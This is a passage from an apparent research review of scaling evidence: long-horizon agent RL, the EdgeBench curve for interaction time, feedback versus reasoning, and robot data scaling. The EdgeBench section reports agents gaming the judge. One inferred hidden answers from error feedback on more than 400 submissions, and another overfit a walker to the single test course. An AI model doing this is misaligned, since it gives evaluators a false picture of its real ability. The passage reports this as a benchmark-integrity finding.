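In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to research questions by searching the web and inspecting images. The agent, built on Qwen3.5-9B, first imitated about 27,000 recorded examples. The researchers then trained it with RL for 25 updates, raising the limit on each attempt from 25 turns to 50 and then 75. The average number of tool calls rose only from 14.3 to 21.7, so a typical attempt ended long before the 75-turn limit. On six benchmarks, the agent scored 0.4 to 3.4 points above DeepVoyager-VL,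 an agent of similar size trained without RL.

Tai and colleagues also tried a limit of 75 turns from the start. Validation scores began at about the same level as in a 25-turn run and then fell, which they take as a reason to raise the limit in stages. However, the stronger teacher model that guided this run may have caused the fall. The main run dropped the teacher after five updates, and the 25-turn run, which kept it for ten, also declined.

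Long attempts were also slow. Collecting the attempts for one update took an average of 15 minutes at the first limit and 25 minutes after the limit changed. Failed attempts used more tool calls than successful ones throughout, so much of the extra time went on failed searches.

### Short stretches joined by summaries

In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) train a model on short stretches of reasoning that it can chain together to work for longer. The model works on a mathematics problem for up to 16,000 tokens, writes a summary of one or two paragraphs, discards the rest, and starts again from the problem and the summary. This cycle can repeat many times. In training, the model gets a problem and a summary and writes one stretch, and a grader checks the answer at the end. Saved summaries let the model practise late cycles without working through the early ones again.

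They tested versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the November 2025 round of HMMT, a mathematics competition that took place after the model's release:

| Training | Use of summaries in the test | Token budget in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | no | 16,000 | 40% |
| Ordinary RL, attempts up to 32,000 tokens | no | 32,000 | 48% |
| No further training | yes | 192,000 | 57% |
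| Ordinary RL, attempts up to 32,000 tokens | yes | 192,000 | 60% |
| RL on single stretches with summaries | yes | 192,000 | 66% |

The last model got nearly 70% with 512,000 tokens, 32 times the length of a training stretch. The summaries and the larger budget raised accuracy by 17 points without any training, and training on summaries added about 10. Part of the advantage over ordinary RL in one long stretch comes from having more tokens. Wu and colleagues could not reliably run RL with attempts longer than 32,000 tokens, so nobody knows how a model trained on full-length attempts would have compared.

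Cutting the stretches to 8,000 tokens did no harm, but at 4,000 tokens nearly half of them ended before the model reached an answer, and accuracy fell.

The experiment is limited evidence about long tasks because the problems themselves never got longer. Each stretch is a complete attempt at the same problem, and the model most often used the summary to check its earlier work. The method therefore gives a model more time on a short task, much like other uses of inference compute. An agent halfway through a long task, such as moving a company's database, has no final answer to grade, and its earlier actions have already changed the files it is working on.

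### Scoring the parts of a long attempt

Developers can also divide the reward for a long attempt without splitting up the attempt itself, as Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026) do in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*. Ordinary RL treats two attempts at a simulated science experiment alike if both score 0.4, even if the model gathers the right objects but misreads the result in one, and reasons well but misses some of the objects in the other.

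Terzolo and colleagues have the model grade each attempt from 1 to 5 on a fixed list of skills, then divide the attempt's reward among the skills in proportion to each grade minus one. Suppose two attempts each receive a reward of 0.4, and the first gets 5 for gathering and 1 for reasoning while the second gets the opposite grades. All of the first attempt's reward then counts towards gathering, and all of the second's towards reasoning. The average for each skill is 0.2, so the first attempt is 0.2 above average in gathering and 0.2 below in reasoning. Training applies each difference mainly around the turn that the model judges to have decided how well it used that skill.

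With Qwen3-4B, the method beat ordinary RL by 11.5 points in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulator with a limit of 30 turns, and by 9.8 points in a grid puzzle with a limit of 10. It made no clear difference to question answering with a limit of 5 turns or to research reports with a limit of 10. The method helped most where the model often used one skill well and another poorly in the same attempt. Length alone does not explain the differences, because the grid puzzle and the research reports had the same limit.

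The split reward may explain only part of the result, because the full method also has the model retry failed attempts and imitate the successful retries. The comparison also matched the number of updates but not the compute. In ScienceWorld, an update took 11% less time than in ordinary RL, but in the three tasks with shorter limits it took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long.

### Whether models need long training tasks

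These experiments help show whether a model has to train on long tasks or can train on short ones and combine them. Practice on isolated parts does not seem to be enough. The single-problem run of Motwani and colleagues is one piece of evidence for this. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that RL on a single operation, such as inserting an item into a data structure, brought only marginal gains on long sequences of that operation. RL on sequences improved performance on both the single operation and the long sequences. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), researchers removed some skills from training and then restored them. The restored skills carried over well to deeper chains when they were restored within chains, but not when they were restored in isolation.

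Training on short tasks helps models with somewhat longer ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on chains of two problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%, and three larger models gained 10 to 27 percentage points. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a model trained on arithmetic puzzles with three or four numbers solved nearly 70% of puzzles with five numbers and about 40% of those with six, when it had 32 tries at each puzzle.

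In these experiments, this carry-over extended to tasks at most a few times longer than those in training. On the logic problems of Wang and colleagues, accuracy fell to the level of guessing at about three times the training depth. Wu and colleagues describe earlier methods for extending reasoning as levelling off at three to four times the training length. In a small test in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a model that had learned four-step workflows perfectly by imitation completed only 25% of eight-step workflows and none with sixteen steps. If the threefold limit also held for large models on real work, developers would need training tasks of more than 30 hours to build an agent that could handle 100-hour jobs.

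An explicit procedure can sometimes help a model handle much longer tasks, as the summaries did. In *RoboHiMan* (2025), robot models without a planner almost never completed tasks that combined several skills. A rule-based planner helped substantially, especially when the training data also included combined tasks.

On balance, models seem to need training tasks long enough that they have to join parts together, but not as long as the work they will eventually do. A good procedure for joining parts can then make up much of the difference in length, if the work divides into parts that someone can check separately. Mathematics problems suit this well. None of these experiments addresses Cotra's doubts about whether a six-month project can be divided cleanly.

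### The missing curve for length

No published study appears to vary the length of agents' training tasks, hold total compute equal and fit a curve to the results. Wang and colleagues fitted a curve, but it shows how much training is needed to master each length, not how much a model gains from longer tasks when compute is fixed. Zhang, Meng and colleagues used the same number of updates at every limit, so higher limits used more compute. Motwani and colleagues held compute equal but compared only a few ways of using it.

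Two studies from October 2026 partly test the effect of task length. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model trained on long recorded attempts at command-line tasks beat a rival built on the same base model by 3%, with less than a tenth as many attempts. This favours long examples, but each one contains more tokens, so the saving in compute may be much smaller. *RoboJEPA* (2026) fits curves for a model that predicts the consequences of a robot's actions. Finishing its training with ten-step predictions worked better than finishing with two-step predictions once compute passed about 5 × 10²⁰ operations. However, the ten-step version also used some sharper images, and predicting ten steps is a different skill from carrying out a long task.

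Without such a curve, a developer cannot tell whether long attempts are more useful than the larger number of short ones that could be run instead. He and colleagues measured the equivalent trade-off for variety. Their exponents are doubtful, but no comparable measurement exists for task length. The evidence on length mainly supports lengthening tasks in stages.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman found in 2023 that a task's length changed the coefficient of a scaling law for RL but not its exponent, according to Zhang, Meng and colleagues. If this also holds for language models, longer tasks would need more compute by a constant factor, but each doubling of compute would still cut the error by the same proportion.

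The tasks in these experiments are also fairly short. A person could solve a chain of five school problems in perhaps ten minutes. Training attempts for coding agents in *Arctic-SWE* (2026) run to at most 100 turns and about 131,000 tokens. *KLong* (2026) trains on longer tasks. Its RL stages are labelled 2H, 4H and 6H, apparently for time limits in hours, but the tasks include long-running experiments, so the agent may spend much of that time waiting. Even six hours is much shorter than the days-long tasks that finished models now attempt.

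## Tests in which finished models work for hours or days

When a finished model works on a task for hours or days, its weights stay fixed, so it can keep what it learns from its mistakes only in its context window (the text it can take into account at once) or in files it saves. The broadest test of this kind is *EdgeBench*, released in July 2026 by ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of the Chinese company behind TikTok. *EdgeBench* reports that average performance rises with interaction time along a regular curve, and presents this as a scaling law for learning from real-world environments.

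### Tasks that last at least twelve hours

EdgeBench has 134 tasks, and an agent can work on each for at least 12 hours. The tasks consist of 39 problems in science and machine learning, 36 software projects, 19 optimisation problems, 19 professional tasks in fields such as finance and law, 13 projects in machine-checked mathematics, and 8 games. For tasks where the developers recorded the effort human experts need, the average was 57.2 hours and the maximum was 320. ByteDance Seed (2026) says in its announcement that more than 90% of the tasks are new, which makes it less likely that models saw the solutions in training.

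The agent gets feedback in two ways. It can run its own tests or simulations in its workspace as often as it likes. It can also submit its work to a judge on a separate system, which runs hidden tests and returns a score, an error report or comments, but it must wait between submissions. The system also grades a snapshot of the work at regular intervals so that the researchers can follow progress between submissions, but it does not show the agent the results.

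The environments are simulations. They are "real-world" in that they contain real data, code and documents, but no customer or laboratory responds to what the agent does.

In one task, the agent has to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves, starting from the detectors' data. GPT-5.5 worked on this for 12 hours and raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0. Of its 224 submissions, only 27 improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. The largest jump came in the fifth hour. The judge scores each part of the analysis separately, and its feedback showed that the agent was losing the most points on the speed and separation of the two black holes. The agent concentrated on that part and raised its score there from 64 to 89, which added about 7 points to the total because the part counts for 30%. In the finished analysis, the plots of frequency over time still scored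 below 45.

### A curve for interaction time

In the main experiment, five models made three 12-hour runs at every task. This took about 24,000 hours, and longer runs and side experiments brought the total to roughly 38,000. Progress on single tasks was irregular. Some scores rose steadily, some levelled off early, and others stayed flat for hours before a breakthrough. The averages over all 134 tasks were smooth:

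| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

*EdgeBench* fits these averages with a log-sigmoid curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here S(t) is the average, over all tasks, of the best score so far after t hours. S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, and t_mid is the time the curve takes to get halfway there. The exponent β sets how steeply the score climbs on a logarithmic time axis.

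Suppose S_max is 60 points, t_mid is 1 hour and β is 0.6. The score is then 30 points after 1 hour, 36 after 2, 49 after 12 and 52 after 24, so the second 12 hours add only 3 points. Reaching 57 points would take about 135 hours. Each doubling of the time multiplies the ratio of points won to points still available by 2^β, which is about 1.5 in this example.

#### Where the formula comes from

*EdgeBench* derives the curve from a simple model of how work builds on itself. A task consists of many small pieces of score, and each piece the agent has earned makes some of the others easier to earn. A program that runs makes its remaining bugs easier to find, for example, and a proved lemma helps with the next theorem. If x is the share of the attainable score that the agent has earned, S/S_max, then progress depends both on what it has to build on, x, and on what is left to earn, 1 − x:

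dx/d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

Progress is fastest at x = 0.5, where x(1 − x) is 0.25, compared with 0.09 at x = 0.1 and x = 0.9.

The logarithm of time comes from an assumption about search. If each level of difficulty has three times as many possibilities to explore as the one before, an agent that explores at a constant rate needs three times as long for each new level. The level it has reached therefore grows with the logarithm of time.

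To solve the equation, we put everything that involves x on one side and integrate:

log(x/(1 − x)) = β log(t/t_mid)

Solving this for x and multiplying by S_max gives the log-sigmoid curve.

The derivation assumes that the pieces of a task an agent has already earned help it earn the remaining ones, fairly evenly across the whole task. A long chain of prerequisites violates this assumption, because most of what the agent has earned does not help with the next step. For the average over many tasks to follow a single log-sigmoid, the tasks must also have similar midpoints and speeds. *EdgeBench* lists these conditions and says the curve can fail without them. It does not show that its tasks meet them, and the mixture of early plateaus and late breakthroughs suggests that their midpoints differ a good deal.

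### How much the close fit shows

The fitted curves account for 99.8% of the variation in the average scores (R² = 0.998). This is weaker evidence for the law than it appears, because much of the agreement follows from how the researchers construct the averages. A best-so-far score can never fall or rise above 100, and averaging 402 runs per model smooths out the jumps in individual runs. Almost any flexible curve that rises and then flattens would fit the result well. Even a curve that never flattens can have a high R², as a straight line against the logarithm of compute did in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*.

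*EdgeBench* compares the log-sigmoid with other curves. The log-sigmoid's typical error was 0.390 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 0.398, 0.402 and 0.404 for three other S-shaped curves. A straight line against the logarithm of time, which has one fewer parameter, had an error of 0.717. The data support an S-shape but hardly favour one S-shape over another. *EdgeBench* acknowledges this and prefers the log-sigmoid because of the mechanism behind it.

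The choice of curve matters because the other curves suggest different mechanisms. The log-probit curve, which had an error of 0.398, arises if each piece of score has its own difficulty and the difficulties follow a log-normal distribution. The average score would then rise simply because the agent gets through the easy pieces first, even if no piece helps with any other. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) argues more generally that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on the environment, particularly on how often the learner meets each kind of situation, and less on the learner. If so, t_mid and β may reflect the mixture of tasks in EdgeBench as much as the models' ability to learn.

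The steepest point could distinguish some of these curves, because it comes at 50% of the ceiling for the log-sigmoid, 37% for the Gompertz curve and 63% for the Weibull. But Claude Opus 4.8 already had 39 points after two hours, which is more than half of any ceiling below 78. The most informative part of the curve is therefore probably the first two hours, and running the agents for days adds little to this test.

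#### Forecasts and ceilings

The researchers also tested how well the curve forecasts scores by fitting it to the first 6.5 hours of the 12-hour run and predicting the rest. The typical error was below one point for every model. However, going from 6.5 to 12 hours is less than one doubling, and the scores rose by only 2 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12. A straight line through the scores at 4 and 6 hours, on a logarithmic time axis, is a much cruder method but does nearly as well, predicting the 12-hour scores of all five models to within about 1.5 points.

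ByteDance also ran four models for 28 hours on 80 tasks and two models for 72 hours on 18 tasks. The log-sigmoid matched these runs closely, but the researchers fitted it to each whole run. Predicting hour 72 from the first 12 hours would be a much harder test, since the running time would double more than two and a half times.

The ceiling, S_max, is especially hard to estimate from a 12-hour run. A curve with a ceiling of 57 fits GPT-5.5's scores between 2 and 12 hours to within about 0.2 points. A ceiling of 62 fits about equally well, and a ceiling of 70 is off by at most about 0.3 points. After a week, these three curves would give 55, 58 and 61 points. Data from the first two hours should narrow the range, but *EdgeBench* warns against treating S_max as a limit on what the model could ever do, because a longer run may bring new parts of a task within reach.

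No outside group appears to have published a replication or a detailed critique of the law. ByteDance has released 51 of the tasks and the software that runs them, so others could check the curve on a good part of the benchmark.

### Learning, luck and the judge

A best-so-far score also rises if an agent just keeps guessing. To separate learning from luck, the researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks under two conditions, with 12 hours per task in each. In one, the model worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, started each from scratch, and kept only the best result. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the restarts 36.1. This is the study's best evidence that agents use what they learn during a run, because the total time and the sources of feedback were the same in both conditions.

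The advantage seems to come from keeping earlier work rather than from running one unbroken session. In a side experiment on 14 tasks, agents restarted with an empty context at least every two hours but kept their files, a page of progress notes and the judge's feedback. GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 points this way and 42.6 in the standard set-up, while GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 and 26.1. Results on single tasks varied widely in both directions, so these small gains mean little, but clearing the context did no obvious harm when the agent had good notes.

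On 42 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher after two hours with a context window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000. The gap shrank to 4.4 points by hour 12, whereas it should have grown if the main benefit were a better memory of a long run. Window size also affects the comparison between models. In the main experiment, Opus mostly had the million-token window and finished only 2.9 points ahead of GPT-5.5, whose window was about a quarter of that size.

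More time also gives an agent more chances to learn about the judge instead of the task. While ByteDance was developing the benchmark, one agent had to predict fluid flow around a cylinder. It used the errors reported for more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers, put them in a table and scored a perfect 1.000. The best submission that modelled the physics scored 0.165. In another task, an agent trained a simulated walker that scored 301.5 on the one course the judge used, but averaged about 12 across a hundred others. The developers changed or removed the affected tasks, limited submissions and made some feedback less detailed. They acknowledge that these measures cannot prevent all such strategies, so some of the rise in the official curves could still come from fitting the judge.

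Best-so-far scoring suits work in which people can keep the best draft and throw away the rest, but in many jobs an early mistake affects everything that follows. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tested agents on 32 everyday projects in a simulated world of 70 web applications, where later stages depend on earlier decisions and a project can take thousands of steps. The best model fully completed 38.5% of the subtasks, and no model completed a whole project. On a sample of subtasks, agents did substantially worse within a project than when they attempted the same subtasks alone. These results are consistent with EdgeBench, whose curve describes jobs in which an agent can always go back to its best version. The curve does not show that an agent will become more reliable the longer it works.

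People may also gain more than agents do from working for many hours. *EdgeBench* cites a 2026 comparison by Mang and colleagues in which agents levelled off during a long coding contest but strong human contestants kept improving. That study covered only one kind of contest, and the people might have levelled off later.

### Whether learning speed doubles every three months

*EdgeBench* also reports that newer models learn faster. The researchers chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, roughly 7 points on average, and measured how many points each model gained within two hours. This gain grew roughly eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, or one doubling about every 74 days. The headline rate in *EdgeBench* is slower, a doubling about every three months, and comes from a line through the two leading models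 at each release date.

A larger share of newer models' submissions improved on their previous best score, so these models seem to get more out of each round of feedback. The number of submissions rose in some model families but not in others.

The doubling time is less reliable because a ratio between two gains depends heavily on the smaller one. If an older model gains 3 points and a newer one gains 24, the increase is eightfold, but if the older model had gained 5, it would be less than fivefold. The trend also cannot last long on these tasks because the scale ends at 100. A model that starts at 7 can gain at most 93 points, so one that already gains 25 has less than two doublings left.

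It is also unclear how much of the gain is learning. Two models can score the same on a first attempt even if one is much better at programming, because both may misunderstand the judge's requirements. Once feedback corrects this, the better model improves faster using skills it already had. The measure therefore mixes the ability to learn from feedback with general ability, and a forecaster could reasonably treat it as another index of how quickly models improve at long tasks.

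That improvement comes from new models rather than longer runs. GPT-5.4 needed six hours to reach 36.5 points on the full benchmark, while GPT-5.5, released seven weeks later, reached 36.8 in two hours.

### What outside feedback adds

EdgeBench shows that agents improve when they have more time and feedback, but it does not show how much of the improvement comes from the feedback. Shen and colleagues argued that another step in an environment supplies information that longer thinking cannot. Li and Shi (2026) formalize this argument in *Interaction Scaling* and test it on computer programs, slides and other products.

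They distinguish internal from external uses of compute. When a model reasons for longer or makes more attempts, all the new text comes from the same weights and the same prompt. When it runs a program and reads the error message, it gets an observation of how the program really behaves. Let A* be the correct answer, Θ the weights, X the prompt and R the model's own review of its draft. Writing I(A*; R) for the amount of information that R carries about A*, a standard result called the data-processing inequality gives

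I(A*; R) ≤ I(A*; (Θ, X))

A review based only on the model's draft cannot contain more information about the correct answer than the weights and the prompt already did. An outside observation, such as a failed test, can add information because it depends on something beyond the model.

The inequality is correct, but as Li and Shi point out, it limits information rather than performance. A prompt that asks for the prime factors of a number already determines the answer, yet a model may need a lot of reasoning to find it. Longer reasoning can therefore help when the model has not yet worked out everything that follows from what it knows. It cannot supply a missing fact, such as an entry in a private database or an undocumented quirk of an old program. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) analyses the case of missing facts with a similar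 model, in which an algorithm can query a fixed language model for many rounds but has no outside source.

#### The experiment with fifteen programs

Li and Shi gave Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, 15 hard programming tasks and compared four ways to use the same number of tokens. The share of tasks solved was:

| Use of the tokens | 1,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
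| Longer reasoning | 60% | 73% | 73% |
| Several attempts, with the tests picking the best | 80% | 78% | 87% |
| One agent that runs the tests and revises | 58% | 93% | 98% |
| A writer and a reviewer that use the test results | 62% | 91% | 100% |

Making several attempts and choosing one worked best with only 1,000 tokens, but methods that revised the program after each test did better with more tokens. The first method used the tests only to choose among finished programs, so it could not solve a task if every attempt had failed. A model given the failing case can write a program that it would otherwise have been unlikely to produce.

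The gap is less clear than the table suggests. When Li and Shi left more of the budget for thinking, reasoning alone solved 13 of the 15 tasks, and the writer and reviewer solved 14 in the corresponding run. The same tests guided the revisions and scored the result, so the model could see part of what it would be scored on. A second set of hidden tests would show whether the repaired programs were correct beyond the cases the model had seen.

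Li and Shi also varied the feedback while keeping a single round of review. A reviewer that only reread the code raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 13, and one that saw the test results raised it from 11 to 14. The gains were equal, but runs with the second reviewer used about 2,600 tokens per task, compared with about 7,100 with the first. For bugs like these, outside feedback mostly reduced the number of tokens needed for repairs. It should matter more when the model cannot find the fault by rereading.

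The experiments with slides and diagrams show such faults. A model that judged screenshots called 14 of 15 diagrams perfect, although a program that measured the position of every element found only 3 without layout faults. Text had run off the edge of the picture, or labels overlapped too slightly for the model to notice. Revising a set of slides with the program's feedback removed 73% of the faults, while using the model's feedback made the slides worse. Li and Shi conclude that an instrument helps only with faults it can detect. Because the program also scored the revisions, its own feedback was guaranteed to produce some improvement, but that cannot explain why the model's feedback made the slides worse on the same measure.

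Interaction time is hard to interpret without knowing how good the feedback is. EdgeBench gives its agents unusually good feedback, with hidden tests available throughout a run. Where feedback is slow or hard to interpret, as in a marketing campaign, an agent could improve much less even if it worked for just as long.

#### MiroThinker and the number of tool calls

The MiroMind team's *MiroThinker* (2025) makes a similar claim about agents that research questions on the web. It calls depth of interaction a third dimension of scaling, alongside model size and context length. The agent can make up to 600 tool calls, such as searches, on one question, while earlier open-source agents made fewer than 100. To fit these calls into a context window of 256,000 tokens, the agent keeps all its reasoning and actions but only the five most recent tool results.

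The main evidence is a comparison of a 30-billion-parameter model before and after RL. After training, the model made many more tool calls, and its accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 8 to 10 points on average. But RL also changed the model's weights, so it may have taught the model to search better, and the longer searches may account for only part of the gain. The MiroMind team also found that some of the extra calls were redundant.

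To isolate the effect of interaction, the team would have to limit the trained model to 50, 100, 200 and 600 calls on the same questions. Without such a test, *MiroThinker* is better evidence for RL with tools than for a scaling law in the number of calls. The title of the next paper on the system, *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), emphasizes verification instead.

### A new axis or a form of inference compute

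Interaction time meets one of the three conditions for a separate scaling axis better than the other two: its returns are regular, at least on average and over about the first day on EdgeBench. It is harder to show that people can increase interaction time while holding compute fixed, or that it contributes anything beyond the compute it uses.

EdgeBench measures elapsed hours, and a 12-hour run normally uses more tokens than a two-hour run, so its curve combines the returns to feedback with the returns to ordinary inference compute. Hours are also a rough measure of feedback or compute because they include time spent waiting for experiments to finish. A faster connection to the same model would also make it appear to learn more quickly. GPT-5.4 had many service interruptions after the sixth hour, which *EdgeBench* suggests may partly explain why the model's later scores departed from the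 forecast.

The comparison with restarts comes closer to holding compute fixed, since both conditions lasted 12 hours. It shows that one long attempt can be better than several short ones. But the agent received feedback in both conditions, so the comparison does not separate the effect of interaction from that of longer reasoning. Li and Shi separated the two effects on 15 short programming tasks, and Shen and colleagues did so on 62 website tasks. Both found an advantage for interaction, but in each case it came from a few tasks.

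For now, interaction time is best classed as a form of inference compute. Li and Shi class it this way too, although they call it a third axis within that category. Because the model's weights do not change during these tests, EdgeBench's law is not evidence that training in more environments or on longer tasks makes models better.

Observations from the environment may still deserve separate treatment, because no amount of compute can supply a fact that the model has no way to infer. A test could give one agent the same number of tokens on every EdgeBench task but vary how often it sees the judge's feedback: never, every two hours, or after each submission. If scores rose steadily with the amount of feedback, forecasters would have a separate curve for feedback. If frequent feedback only helped the agent reach the same score with fewer tokens, they could treat feedback as a way to use inference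 compute more efficiently.

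## Data from robots, vehicles and products in use

Robot developers have to collect most of their training data themselves. Trillions of words were already on the internet when developers began training language models on it, but hardly anyone had recorded the hand movements for folding a shirt. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder calls the field "science rich and data poor". Researchers know from language models that scale matters, but they have no equivalent of the web to start from.

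Most of the robots discussed here learn by imitation rather than RL. A person does a task while sensors record the view and the person's hand movements. From these recordings, called demonstrations, a model learns to produce the same movements when given a similar view. An environment here is a physical place, such as a kitchen or a workshop, so a new environment is a new world in the sense used by He and colleagues.

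### More places or more demonstrations

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports the robot experiment most like those of He and colleagues. Researchers at Tsinghua University and two institutes in Shanghai used hand-held grippers to record people pouring water into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its pad. They recorded 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different bottle or mouse in each place, and trained models on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these place-object pairs. A robot arm then tried the task in eight new places with new objects, and testers scored each step.

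The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law in the number of pairs, M:

1 − S = β·M^(−α)

S is the score, from 0 to 1, and β and α are constants. The researchers left out a floor, which would have been a third constant, because six data points were too few to fit it. They predicted that the mouse task would need 1,191 pairs for a score of 0.99. The robot scored about 0.93 with 32 pairs, so the prediction implies an exponent of roughly 0.5, and halving the shortfall from a perfect score would take almost four times as many pairs. He et al. estimated an exponent of 0.44 for new software worlds, though the similarity may be chance.

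More demonstrations in the same place stopped helping at about 50 per pair, or 400 in total with 8 pairs, 800 with 16 and 1,600 with 32. New places helped even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. The researchers then recorded 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places for two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people did the recording in one afternoon, and the robot succeeded in new places about 90% of the time.

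So few places were enough partly because the robot used a vision model already trained on a great many images. The water-pouring robot scored 0.90 with that model and 0.03 with an untrained one. Each robot model also learned only one task, so the law doesn't predict how many places or demonstrations a robot would need to handle tasks it wasn't trained on. *RoboPocket* (2026) used the mouse task again to check a phone-based recording system against the law, but it also used 32 places, which leaves the prediction for 1,191 places untested.

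### Homes, and robots already at work

For *π0.5* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence trained versions of a robot model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations, using the same number of unique samples for each. The robots then did four chores, such as making a bed and putting dishes in a sink, in mock homes that were new to them. Performance generally rose with the number of locations, though the company fitted no curve. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a control trained on data from the test homes. For these chores, then, being in an unfamiliar home hardly reduced performance after training on about a hundred locations, so data from another thousand homes could have added little.

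Data from many homes worked best in combination with other data. The training data included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in homes, and much more from other kinds of robots, laboratory tasks and the web. Without these other sources, both the model trained on data from 104 locations and the control trained on data from the test homes did significantly worse.

In *π0.7* (2026), the company removed the fifth of its robot data with the most varied tasks and compared the resulting model with one trained without a random fifth. Both models had the same amount of data, but the one without the varied tasks did substantially worse on short tasks that neither had been trained on. This is good evidence that variety helps, though the varied data may also have contained movements closer to the test tasks. The company also says that with so large a dataset, it is hard to know which tasks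 are really new.

Robots at work also produce many clumsy or failed attempts. To test whether these are useful, Physical Intelligence ranked its laundry demonstrations by speed and quality and trained on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. Adding the poorer demonstrations could make the model worse, but the model kept improving when the training data included labels for speed and quality. A fleet of working robots may therefore be a good source of data only if a person or program can grade what the robots do.

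Physical Intelligence ran a more direct test with Weave, a partner whose robots handle laundry. When Weave's data was included in pretraining, runs of missed grasps fell by 42% and human interventions by 50%. The models compared were otherwise similar, so the data probably caused the improvement, but the data and the test came from the same line of work. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that existing robot scaling laws mostly describe training before deployment. None predicts how quickly a deployed robot would improve with experience.

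### Hours of human video

Recording people is much easier than recording robots. A worker wears a head-mounted camera, and software estimates hand positions in each frame. General-purpose models now use such data too. According to Vedder, GPT-6 Astra was the first public model pretrained on both first-person video and recordings of remotely controlled robots, and it can direct a robot through basic tasks without further training.

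Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, fitted a law to this kind of data. Their collection has 20,854 hours of video, most of it from 9,869 everyday scenes. They trained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours and measured L, the average squared error when a model predicts the hand and wrist movements in recordings it has not seen:

L = 0.024 − 0.003·ln(D)

The fit is almost perfect (R² = 0.998), but the formula cannot be right as printed. Zheng and colleagues define D as the number of hours, but the squared error would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. If D is in thousands of hours, the error falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the range they tested, which is plausible. Even then, the error would reach zero at about 3 million hours, so the formula must stop holding before that.

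They also report no sign of diminishing returns, but this is true only on a logarithmic scale. Under this law, going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours helps no more than going from 1,000 to 2,000, though it takes ten times as much recording. Real robots improved as well, which is the more useful result. Robots trained on 1,000 hours of video and then on some robot demonstrations completed on average 30% of five difficult tasks, such as unscrewing a bottle cap, while those trained on 20,000 hours completed 71%. They gained about 9 or 10 points per doubling. Three more doublings at this rate would bring the score to nearly 100%, so this trend must also flatten soon on these tasks.

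*Motus2* (2026) found the same straight line with four amounts of stereo video between 2,000 and 20,000 hours. Its test recordings were separate from its training recordings, but they may have shown some of the same scenes.

*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) increased human video from zero to 7,831 hours in four equal steps while keeping the robot data, the number of training steps and the later practice on each task the same. Success on four real tasks rose with each increase, so the benefit did not come from extra compute. However, with 20 trials per task, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, which is too wide to determine the shape of the curve relating success to hours of video.

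The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that controlled scaling studies of robots are rare and that small numbers of trials leave the scaling exponents uncertain. It also cites an analysis of 327 papers in which robot performance generally improved as a power law in data, model size and compute, and improved faster than performance on language tasks. However, researchers are probably more likely to publish scaling curves that show improvement.

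None of the three video experiments separates the effect of more hours from the effect of more places. Larger collections almost certainly covered more workshops and kitchens as well as more time in each, and the gripper experiments suggest that the new places mattered more. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), which presents a collection of first-person recordings of skilled work, draws partly on the gripper study and *π0.5* to decide which properties of the data matter. Testing whether new places also matter more than extra hours in human video would require comparing 10,000 hours from a hundred workplaces with 10,000 hours from ten thousand workplaces.

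The value of human video may also depend on robot data. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) reports that adding human video at the last stage of training roughly doubled performance in four situations that appeared only in the video. The benefit grew as the earlier robot training became more varied. In a task where robots sorted eggs by colour, models trained only on robot data stopped improving after about 60% of that data, but models that also had human video kept improving with more robot data. A scaling law fitted to each kind of data separately would not capture this interaction.

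Some scaling curves for robot models are already flattening. *RoboJEPA* reports a prediction error close to the estimated floor for its present data and training. Its best forecasts came from a power law whose exponent changes as compute grows. The ordinary power law with a floor had two to three times the forecast error on held-out runs.

### Generalist's half-million hours

The largest collection belongs to Generalist, a robotics company that trains its models from scratch on recordings of physical work. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes 270,000 hours of recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company pretrained models on different amounts of this data, fine-tuned them on 16 sets of tasks, and fitted

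L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

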